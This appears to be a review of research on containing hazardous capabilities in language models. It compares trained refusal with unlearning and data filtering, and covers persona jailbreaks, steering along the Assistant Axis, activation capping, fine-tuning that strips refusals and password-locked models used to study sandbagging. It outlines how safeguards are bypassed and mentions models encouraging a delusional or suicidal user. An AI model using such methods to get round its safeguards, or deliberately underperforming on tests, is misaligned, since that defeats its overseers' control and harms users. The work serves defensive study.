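# Containing hazardous capabilities in AI models: suppression by a trained persona compared with removal from the weights

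## Two ways to contain a hazardous capability

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns from an enormous body of human writing and picks up skills that nobody set out to teach it. A few of those skills could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

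A developer can keep a hazardous skill out of use in two broad ways. One is to train the model to play a character who declines to use the skill, so that the model still has it but does not normally show it. The other is to try to produce a model that lacks the skill altogether. Commercial chatbots rely heavily on trained refusal. Removal is harder, and whether it holds up any better depends on who later obtains the model and what further training it goes through.

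### How a language model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in books, web pages, computer code and forum threads. After each round of predictions, the developer adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to make its predictions slightly better. Predicting well requires knowledge; for instance, a network cannot reliably continue a worked multiplication without having learned something about how to multiply. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue almost any document but has no settled habit of answering questions.

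Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it mostly on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Refusals come largely from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Strictly, the term includes post-training, but people mostly use it for later training of a finished model, such as when a law firm adapts it to its own documents or someone tries to undo its refusals.

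Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it without supervision and train it further, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers use it over the internet. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model is therefore likely to appear fairly soon in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it.

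### The persona selection model

What post-training does to a network is partly a matter of theory. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out one influential account in *The Persona Selection Model*, drawing on ideas that had circulated for some years. They argue that a network has to model people's beliefs, aims and manner of speaking to predict pretraining text, such as how a forum quarrel continues or what a character in a novel does next. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training, in their account, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

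The selection works roughly like weighing evidence. After pretraining, the network holds many hypotheses about the Assistant's character, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. When the developer trains the network to give a particular reply to a request, the hypotheses that predicted that reply gain weight and the others lose it. Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the content of a conversation can change which one appears.

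If this is right, teaching the Assistant to withhold something may not affect what the other characters could say, or the knowledge they all draw on. Evidence from inside the networks is consistent with this. Marks and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which under 1% of a post-trained model's features (internal patterns that represent particular concepts) were new since pretraining. Features specific to post-trained models often relate to refusal and similar behaviours. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a network's activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the same traits after post-training. However, these findings concern traits and concepts in general, not hazardous skills. Marks and colleagues also concede that present tools may be better at detecting reused features than new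 ones. Their case rests mostly on results that were already known, which test a theory less strictly than predictions made in advance.

Researchers disagree about whether anything besides the Assistant character has goals and acts on them. On one view, nicknamed the shoggoth after a fictional tentacled monster, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the simulation and has no goals, so any goals belong to the character. An intermediate view is that the network learns a router in post-training, a simple mechanism that selects which persona to run and may in effect serve a goal that none of the personas has.

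Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, one that the model tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and had the model continue the user's words. In their example, it wrote the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model mostly chose the two outcomes about equally often. The Assistant's preferences evidently influenced what the model wrote for the user. This can be explained in some way under each of the rival views, which shows how hard it is to decide between them. The same model also refused to continue a document of dangerous instructions that contained no dialogue. Trained refusal can therefore extend somewhat beyond the character the developer intended it for, which is a point in its favour.

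### Suppressing a skill and removing it

Suppose a model learned a restricted recipe in pretraining, from a few pages scattered through its training text. Its developer wants to prevent anyone from extracting the recipe while keeping the model good at cooking in general.

To build a persona overlay, the developer writes many dialogues in which users ask for the recipe, some openly and some under a pretext, and trains the Assistant character to decline. This training doesn't have to remove the quantities or the order of the steps from the network, because a refusal scores just as well whether or not the network still contains them.

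Weight-level removal targets the recipe itself, and there are three kinds. Unlearning starts from the finished model. The developer collects a forget set, here the pages with the recipe, and a retain set of ordinary cookery, then trains the model to do badly on the forget set while maintaining its performance on the retain set. RMU, a widely studied unlearning method, does this by scrambling the network's internal activity on the unwanted text. Data filtering removes the recipe pages before pretraining, so the network is never trained on them. Architectural separation lets the recipe pages update only a reserved group of weights, which the developer can later switch off or delete.

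The names can mislead, because suppression also changes the weights. Training the Assistant to decline adjusts the same kind of numbers as unlearning does, sometimes more of them. A capability has been removed only if the mechanism that produces the hazardous output is gone, whatever the developer intended. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, class training on demonstrations or human preferences as mainly suppression. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, but they cite several studies in which the unlearned knowledge later came back.

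*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies the results of unlearning by depth. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the unwanted material under ordinary prompting, but the knowledge may persist. Most gradient-based unlearning methods achieve only this. In attenuation, the internal representation is weaker but still present. True forgetting would hold even against someone who can inspect and alter the weights, and the survey calls it an open challenge.

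*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) adopts a stricter definition, under which an unlearned model must be at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. If the recipe pages also taught the model something useful about emulsions, a properly unlearned model must lose that too, to the extent that the retrained model would lack it. A method that keeps the useful part may be valuable, but under this definition it counts as editing or suppression. Data filtering produces the model that unlearning tries to imitate, provided the filter catches everything.

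### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone draws them out fully, while its propensities are what it tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that assessing risk requires both, since a dangerous skill causes harm only to the extent that the system uses it. It also warns that existing tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which would probably do worse at persuasion than its skills alone suggest.

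A model's propensity to act unsafely does not simply track its capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between models' scores for choosing unsafe actions and a standard measure of their general ability. The comparison was across models and did not isolate any one dangerous skill, but it is evidence against the hope that more capable models will automatically be safer. In the recipe example, an overlay lowers the model's propensity to hand over the recipe, while removal aims to eliminate its capability to produce it. A test that only counts how often the model gives the recipe away measures propensity, even if the developer reports the result as capability.

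Siddiqui and colleagues think that developers should pursue alignment and capability control as separate goals. Alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values, depends on context, because an explanation that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. An attacker can exploit this by supplying a false context, typically by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. For a small class of outputs that no context could justify, Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want capability control, meaning hard limits that do not depend on how the model interprets the situation. The term is broader than removal because it also covers filters on a deployed system's inputs and outputs, which leave the model's abilities unchanged.

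They also argue on practical grounds that a developer who regards containment as a by-product of post-training will tend to work only on post-training, and neglect what could be done earlier with the data or later with the running system. They conjecture that most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment comes from restricting capabilities, and point to models that refuse harmless requests. This remains a conjecture because current training pipelines mix alignment with capability restriction, which makes their effects on performance hard to separate.

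Siddiqui and colleagues consider the objection that a perfectly aligned model would need no further restriction because it would never misuse what it knows. They again answer that misleading context can deceive it. This seems right for any existing model, but it does not fully answer the objection, which assumes a model that nobody could fool. A stronger reply is that alignment is stored in the weights, so people who have the weights can train it away.

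The other objection is that knowledge in a large network is too spread out and interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning. Advocates of removal concede more here, accepting that perfect removal may be impossible and that a capable model might even work out a missing fact from harmless ones. They maintain that making extraction harder is still worthwhile, because most realistic attackers have limited resources.

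### Four situations a safeguard may face

How well a safeguard works depends on what is done to the model afterward. An ordinary user can only type prompts, and developers build persona overlays chiefly with this user in mind. A hazardous recipe is reasonably secure as long as the Assistant stays in character and recognizes pretexts, but a user who elicits a different character may still get it. If the recipe has been successfully removed from the weights, no character can recall it, and the user can get only what the model can deduce.

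Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples, and the company runs the training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises work in which Zhan and colleagues stripped the protections from a closed model through such a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the danger extends to every model with fine-tuning access, which includes most commercial ones. The company keeps some control because it can inspect the examples and close the account. But if the examples pass inspection, the customer can train the Assistant to be forthcoming about recipes in general, without including the hazardous one. That may be enough to undo suppression by a persona. If the recipe had been successfully removed from the weights, the same training would make the Assistant willing to share it but unable to do so.

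Someone who holds the weights faces no such checks and can try as often as they like. Lermen and colleagues, whose work the MAIAM paper also recounts, undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 in computing costs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove safeguards. Input and output filters don't help, because the holder can leave them out. This is why Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence for open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues call data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

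In the remaining situation, there is no attacker, but developers can change the Assistant unintentionally when they train their own models further, for example to improve the models' coding or to fit a new product. Qi and colleagues, whose work the MAIAM paper also summarises, found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken safety training. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also produce broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The changed Assistant might then give the recipe to someone who asks. If the model doesn't contain the recipe, a change in the Assistant's character can't expose it, although the developer could put the recipe back by accident if the new training text contains it.

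### Recovery cost and the meaning of a low score

Nobody can make recovery impossible. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, start from the observation that an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch, so a defender can only make recovery expensive. Recovery cost is the amount of data or computing that a fine-tuning attack needs to bring a capability back to a stated level. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, express what a defender wants as a pair of conditions. Leaving out a term for numerical rounding, they are:

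$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} M_f(a(\theta)) \le \tau$$

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the edited ones. The left-hand condition allows at most a small loss ε in the skills worth keeping. The right-hand condition requires performance on the unwanted skill to stay below a threshold τ for every attack *a* within a budget *B* and every way *f* of posing the question. Recovery cost is the smallest budget at which the right-hand condition fails. Experiments can only give an upper bound on it. A successful attack proves that the recovery cost is no higher than the budget it used, but a failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a better attack with the same budget might have succeeded.

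A suppressed skill can take very little training to restore, even when the edit seems to have left other abilities intact. Proud and Fram tested edits on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using its ability to write Perl programs as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. Five edits, each confined to a single layer of the network, cut the skill substantially while staying within the limits on damage to other abilities. After training on 8 examples, all five edited models regained at least half of the skill they had lost.

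Scores taken before any attack had not revealed this. A low score may mean that the knowledge is gone, that the Assistant is declining to use it, or that the test's format happens not to bring it out. In another experiment, Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, and both refused all 159. The researchers then had a weaker model propose candidate answers and asked the refusing models for a yes or no on each. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it about 91% of the time, against 96% for the untouched model. They still recognised facts they would not state, although the method was useless for extracting answers, because the weaker model's own majority answer did slightly better over all 159 questions.

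If the persona selection model is right, even a sincere denial of knowledge is weak evidence that a network lacks the information. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be sincere, but the network would still have the information.

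Looking inside the network can help separate these cases. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a method from criminal investigation, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and watches for a stronger reaction. The test presents a question with several possible answers and uses the network's internal activity to identify which one the network represents as correct. On a model that other researchers had trained to hide a skill behind a password, this readout found the hidden answer with an accuracy of 0.93, compared with about 0.30 on questions the model had never been able to answer. On a different model, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after unlearning with RMU, close to the level for unknown questions. But Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some unlearned knowledge, so low readout accuracy does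 not show that the knowledge is hard to recover. The readout also failed on a model trained specifically to evade it.

Siddiqui and colleagues list among the field's open problems how to certify that a capability is absent, rather than that it merely fails to appear. The closest thing to a direct test is for developers to attack their own model. In the recipe example, they would fine-tune the treated model and a model that had never seen the recipe on the same few pages, then compare how much training each needed to reproduce the dish. If the treated model needed much less, it still contained some of the recipe before the fine-tuning.

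## The Assistant persona and what moves a model out of it

A persona overlay protects against misuse only while the model stays in its Assistant persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how easily three open-weight models leave that persona: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In each model, they found a direction of internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the model is at a given moment. They then used this direction to push models out of the persona and to keep them in it.

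### Finding the Assistant Axis

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every fragment of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to character traits. Moving the point along the direction for flattery, for example, might make the model's replies more flattering.

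Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. They used five different instructions for playing each role and asked each model the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, invite different answers from different characters. A separate model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that passed. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model as its ordinary self.

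They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The direction that accounted for the most variation put the roles in nearly the same order in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at one end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the others.

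This suggested a simple definition. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The first term is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and the second is the average across the roles it fully plays. An activation's projection onto *v*, or how far it lies along *v*, measures how close the model is to its default persona.

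Something like the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it, the models more often completed a sentence about their job with a supportive profession, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious calling. The main direction of variation in Gemma's base model was also nearly the same as in the finished model, though some of that similarity may come from the text, because both models were reading the same answers, which the finished model had written. Still, both results fit the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character the network could already simulate.

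The whole space of personas accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations when the models answered ordinary chat messages. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the answer's content and syntax. The axis therefore describes who seems to be speaking, but gives little information about what the network has learned about the subject.

### Steering the model in each direction

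To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers used steering, which here meant adding the axis to the activations at a middle layer, or subtracting it, while the model was writing. They tried this on 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually adopt while still saying that they are AI. When steered away from the Assistant, the models more often took on the role completely. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but with steering it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the question.

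Ordinary users, who can't steer activations, can get a similar effect with a prompt. A persona-based jailbreak tells the model to be a character who would go along with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 such attempts from an existing collection that covers 44 categories of harm. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the attempts produced a harmful response. When the models received only the questions, without the character, the rate was 0.5% to 4.5%.

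These models therefore lost most of their restraint when a prompt gave them a different character. Steering them towards the Assistant restored much of it, usually without making them refuse outright. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it. Steering away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful.

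Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the same pattern in Qwen with a different set of harmful requests. When they used one well-known role-play jailbreak, translated into nine languages, Qwen gave clear and useful help 51% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant lowered this to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%.

The exact rates will not apply to current commercial models, because none of the three models that Lu and colleagues tested was a frontier model or was using step-by-step reasoning. The rates also rely on another model to classify responses as harmful, although its labels matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

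### Drift without an attacker

Models can also leave the Assistant persona when nobody is trying to make them, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The target models mostly stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern appeared in all three target models, whichever of the three other models played the user.

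The content of the user's latest message had the most influence on where the model's next reply fell on the axis, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model in its default persona. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature and requests for a distinctive literary voice moved it out of that persona.

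A model can therefore also move back toward the Assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who deals in insider trading, and answered several unethical questions. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back into the Assistant's range. When the researchers reran the next harmful question several times from that point, Qwen refused it about half the time.

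To test whether drift makes harm more likely, the researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played some role, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the opening reply was from the Assistant, the more often harmful answers followed, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models close to the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The type of character also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both are about equally far from the Assistant. A model's position on the axis can therefore show that it has left its usual character, but not what sort of character has replaced it.

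In one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening the model's consciousness, and told them they were not losing touch with reality. In another, with a user in severe distress, Llama failed to recognise an emergency and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

The finding that coding keeps models stable may hold only for short conversations. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real working sessions with AI coding agents and tested 23 models on one that ran to 1,242 turns. At various points in the session, they asked the models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they preferred, and scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points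 lower after the real session than after the filler; for example, a model that would normally say it had no preferences might say it preferred Python.

This is a change of manner, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether it made the models more willing to do harm. They also scored the models' replies, which is not the same as measuring the models' position on the Assistant Axis. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the expected style restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. Control versions suggested that much of this effect came from a general reset of tone rather than from the reminder.

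### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant would reduce jailbreaks but could make the model worse at other things. Lu and colleagues therefore designed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant.

The first step is to measure the projection of the current activation onto the Assistant Axis. The second is to decide what counts as normal. The researchers took 912,000 answers from their earlier experiments, some in the Assistant persona and some in other roles, and looked at how the projections were spread. They tried several cut-off points and got the best balance from the 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the projections fall below. They report that the average Assistant answer also lies near this value. The third step is to clamp anything that falls below the floor:

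$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and τ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of the axis, which raises the projection to 10 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

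Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network, and applied to every fragment of text. Lu and colleagues report that these settings cut harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few settings slightly improved some scores. Capping also prevented the harmful replies when the researchers replayed the conversations about delusion and suicide.

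The size of the benefit is a little uncertain. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. The researchers also chose the settings by how well they did on these tests, which tends to make the result look better, and they reported capping results only for Qwen and Llama. Even after a 60% cut from starting success rates of 65% to 88%, more than a quarter of the attempts would still work, compared with a few per cent when the same questions come without a jailbreak.

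A floor that suits one language may not suit another. Yoo and colleagues computed the axis separately for 31 languages on Qwen. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili, while two separate English runs scored 0.97. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary replies fell below the floor set for English. An English cap would therefore alter the Assistant's normal behaviour in those languages, most of all where training text is scarcest. The researchers did not test how such a cap would change the quality of the replies.

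### Who can apply a cap

Capping happens while the model runs, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. The developer of a closed model could build capping into the service, and users would have no way to turn it off. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers could do the same.

The cap is an extra calculation in the software that runs the network, not part of the weights. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them with standard software therefore gets the uncapped model, without having to disable the cap or even know it exists. Lu and colleagues suggest steering the model during training as an alternative. That would put the effect into the weights, but further training could then gradually remove it.

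A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model could keep the cap in place afterwards, but how much that would help depends on what the training has changed. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models to hold different assumptions about how far other people can be trusted. All four fine-tuned versions shifted away from the Assistant along the axis. Capping limited the shift but did not change the models' new beliefs. These beliefs were not hazardous skills, but the result shows that a model can be back within the Assistant's normal range and still behave as its new training taught it to.

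### Harmful content behind safe answers

Before this work on the Assistant persona, there was already evidence that safety training leaves harmful material in the network. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 13B, an earlier Meta model with safety training, on 100 harmful requests in disguised wording. The model complied with 39% of them. The researchers then had the network begin its answer from the activity in intermediate layers, skipping the later ones. The total rose to 56% when they counted every request that got a response from at least one of these layers. They concluded that safety training creates safeguards in particular layers and does not reduce the harmful capability throughout the network.

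The two percentages are hard to compare directly because the higher one combines attempts at many layers, while the lower one comes from a single attempt per request. The best individual layer reached only 40%, barely above the normal rate. The gain came from different layers letting different requests through, which supports the idea that the safeguards are scattered. The study also counted a response as harmful if the model began to answer or seemed willing to, so the results are evidence of willingness but do not establish that the answers would have been accurate or useful to a criminal.

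Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that refusals depended on how the model saw the user. When they steered it away from seeing the user as selfish, it complied with 52% of the requests. Steering directly against refusal raised the compliance rate much less, by about 8% of its original value. When steered to see the user more favourably, the model also interpreted the same requests more innocently. In such cases the Assistant has misjudged the user. It hasn't really been replaced by another character, so keeping the model in its default persona might not prevent the mistake.

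*Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on protecting open-weight models, cites findings that newer models encode a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. Refusal also involves several directions of activity, where earlier work had found one. Removing refusal can therefore leave the network's handling of harmful content largely intact.

### Fine-tuning that strips refusals

Anyone who can train a model further does not need to find the right prompt. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that were not in the examples. Fine-tuning on up to 100 examples had a similar effect on a small Llama 2 model, although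 its developer had used far more data to make it safe.

In another experiment, the 10 examples trained the models to put obedience first. They contained nothing explicitly harmful, which would help them pass a company's inspection, but they too made both models willing to follow almost any harmful instruction. Training on benign data did less damage.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a jailbreak that the models had kept the underlying abilities. Qi and colleagues tested eleven categories of prohibited activity, and ten examples are far too few to teach a network about that many. The training must mainly have changed what the model would do with what it had already learned.

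Newer models are still vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack, most of them based on fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated responses from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful. In a smaller trial, training on 64 examples brought Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the Assistant Axis study, to 0.86, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model closely related to another model in that study to 0.93.

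Some of the 21 models already had protection against tampering, including a version of circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful output. The protection made little difference to the worst attacks. One method, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model had lost more than half of its score on the knowledge test before any attack. Defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After being tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help a company that limits and inspects its customers' training, but someone with the weights can train for longer.

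Developers may also be able to restore refusals without much training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the direction associated with refusal from the original model into the weights of a version fine-tuned for a specialist field. This could help developers who have weakened the safeguards by accident. The method depends on being able to add or remove refusal while leaving most of the network unchanged, which is the same weakness that attackers exploit.

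### What the network still knows

The default persona worked well against harmful questions asked directly by ordinary users in all three models that Lu and colleagues studied. It often failed when the user gave the model another character to play, and the fine-tuning results suggest that someone with the weights can cheaply remove its refusals. Capping makes the persona more resistant to role-play prompts but does not protect it against fine-tuning.

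None of the capping results shows that a model knows less, and the unchanged score on general knowledge suggests that it knows as much as before. A cap changes activations temporarily and leaves the weights untouched. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a capped model could still recognise hazardous facts that it no longer offered. Proud and Fram ran a similar test with geography questions.

A successful jailbreak is also poor evidence of dangerous expertise. Some of the 44 harm categories, such as hate speech and cheating in exams, require fluency more than specialist knowledge, and a model playing an expert can give a confident answer that is wrong. When Hossain and colleagues made Qwen3-8B as harmful as possible by their rating, ignoring the damage to general performance, its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The model had probably become less able to help anyone do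 harm, despite its higher harmfulness rating.

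## Models trained to hide a skill behind a password

When fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, researchers usually can't tell how much of its skill was already there and how much came from the new examples. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding skills. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. They were concerned that a developer might hide a dangerous skill from safety auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or that a model might deliberately do badly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging.

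### How the lock works

A password lock needs a strong model and a weak one. For the coding task, the strong model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that the researchers had trained on solutions by GPT-4. The weak one was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model with just enough training to make a proper attempt. Both answered the same problems, and the researchers combined their answers into one training set:

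$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

Here *x* is a problem and *y* is an answer. The training set pairs problems on their own with the weak model's answers, and problems that have the password before and after them with the strong model's answers. The researchers took a copy of the DeepSeek model that had not been trained on GPT-4's solutions and trained it on the whole set. They put a wrong password into 80% of the examples with weak answers, so that the model had to learn the correct password. They built similar locks for mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code and for a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

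Experimenters can measure what the locked model can do by giving it the password. They can then judge any attempt to recover the skill without the password by how much of the gap it closes between the model's scores without and with the password. In the terms of the persona selection model, the network has perhaps learned to play a good programmer only when given the password and a poor one otherwise, although Greenblatt and colleagues did not test that interpretation.

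They say a model has a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the skill, such as a translation request with a dictionary attached, doesn't count. Skills that only fine-tuning can bring out don't count either, so this definition of capability is narrower than the one that matters for open-weight models.

### What it takes to unlock a model

The simplest way to unlock a model is to fine-tune it on demonstrations: good answers to some of the problems, without the password. When the task required a long written answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. The multiple-choice test required a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

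Poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden skill. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own full ability, no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, a method that could miss skills the earlier model lacked.

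Training on one subject often unlocked others. With 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or from one level of difficulty, the model recovered about as much skill as with demonstrations from all branches or levels. When a model's coding and mathematics skills were both locked, demonstrations in one also unlocked the other. Transfer was less even on the general knowledge test. Giving each subject its own password didn't prevent the effect, though those locks hid the skills less completely even before the demonstrations.

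In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found that the lock behaved like a gate in eleven models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed low until the network's activity along a certain direction passed a threshold, and then it jumped. Setting the activity to its unlocked value at a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, without changing the weights. A direction derived from school science questions also released withheld answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The gate in this kind of lock therefore seems to control whether the model answers well on any subject, which would explain why the examples that open a lock need not mention the hazardous one.

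Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to grade answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill at coding and at explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any correct answers to reinforce.

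### Releasing a skill and teaching one

One demonstration can't teach a network to program. It can only indicate which of the things the network already does is wanted here. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this difference into a quantity, the excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*})$$

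The first term is the total number of bits needed to encode the training answers, using the model as it was just before it trained on each one. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the answers to the same number of new examples using the finished model, θ\*. The difference is roughly how much useful information training has put into the weights.

Suppose a model trains on 100 examples, and each answer takes 6 bits to encode without the skill and 1 bit with it. If the first example releases the skill, the answers take 6 + 99 = 105 bits. Subtracting the 100 bits they would take if the model had the skill from the start leaves an EDL of 5 bits. If the model has to learn the skill, and the bits per answer fall steadily from 6 to 1 over the run, the answers take about 350 bits and the EDL is about 250 bits.

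Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain why the two cases differ so much. If a network has 1,000 equally plausible ways of responding, an example that fits only one of them supplies about 10 bits, which is enough to identify it. A skill made up of many separate facts can't be learned from one example. A learner who draws examples at random needs about 519 of them on average to see each of 100 facts at least once.

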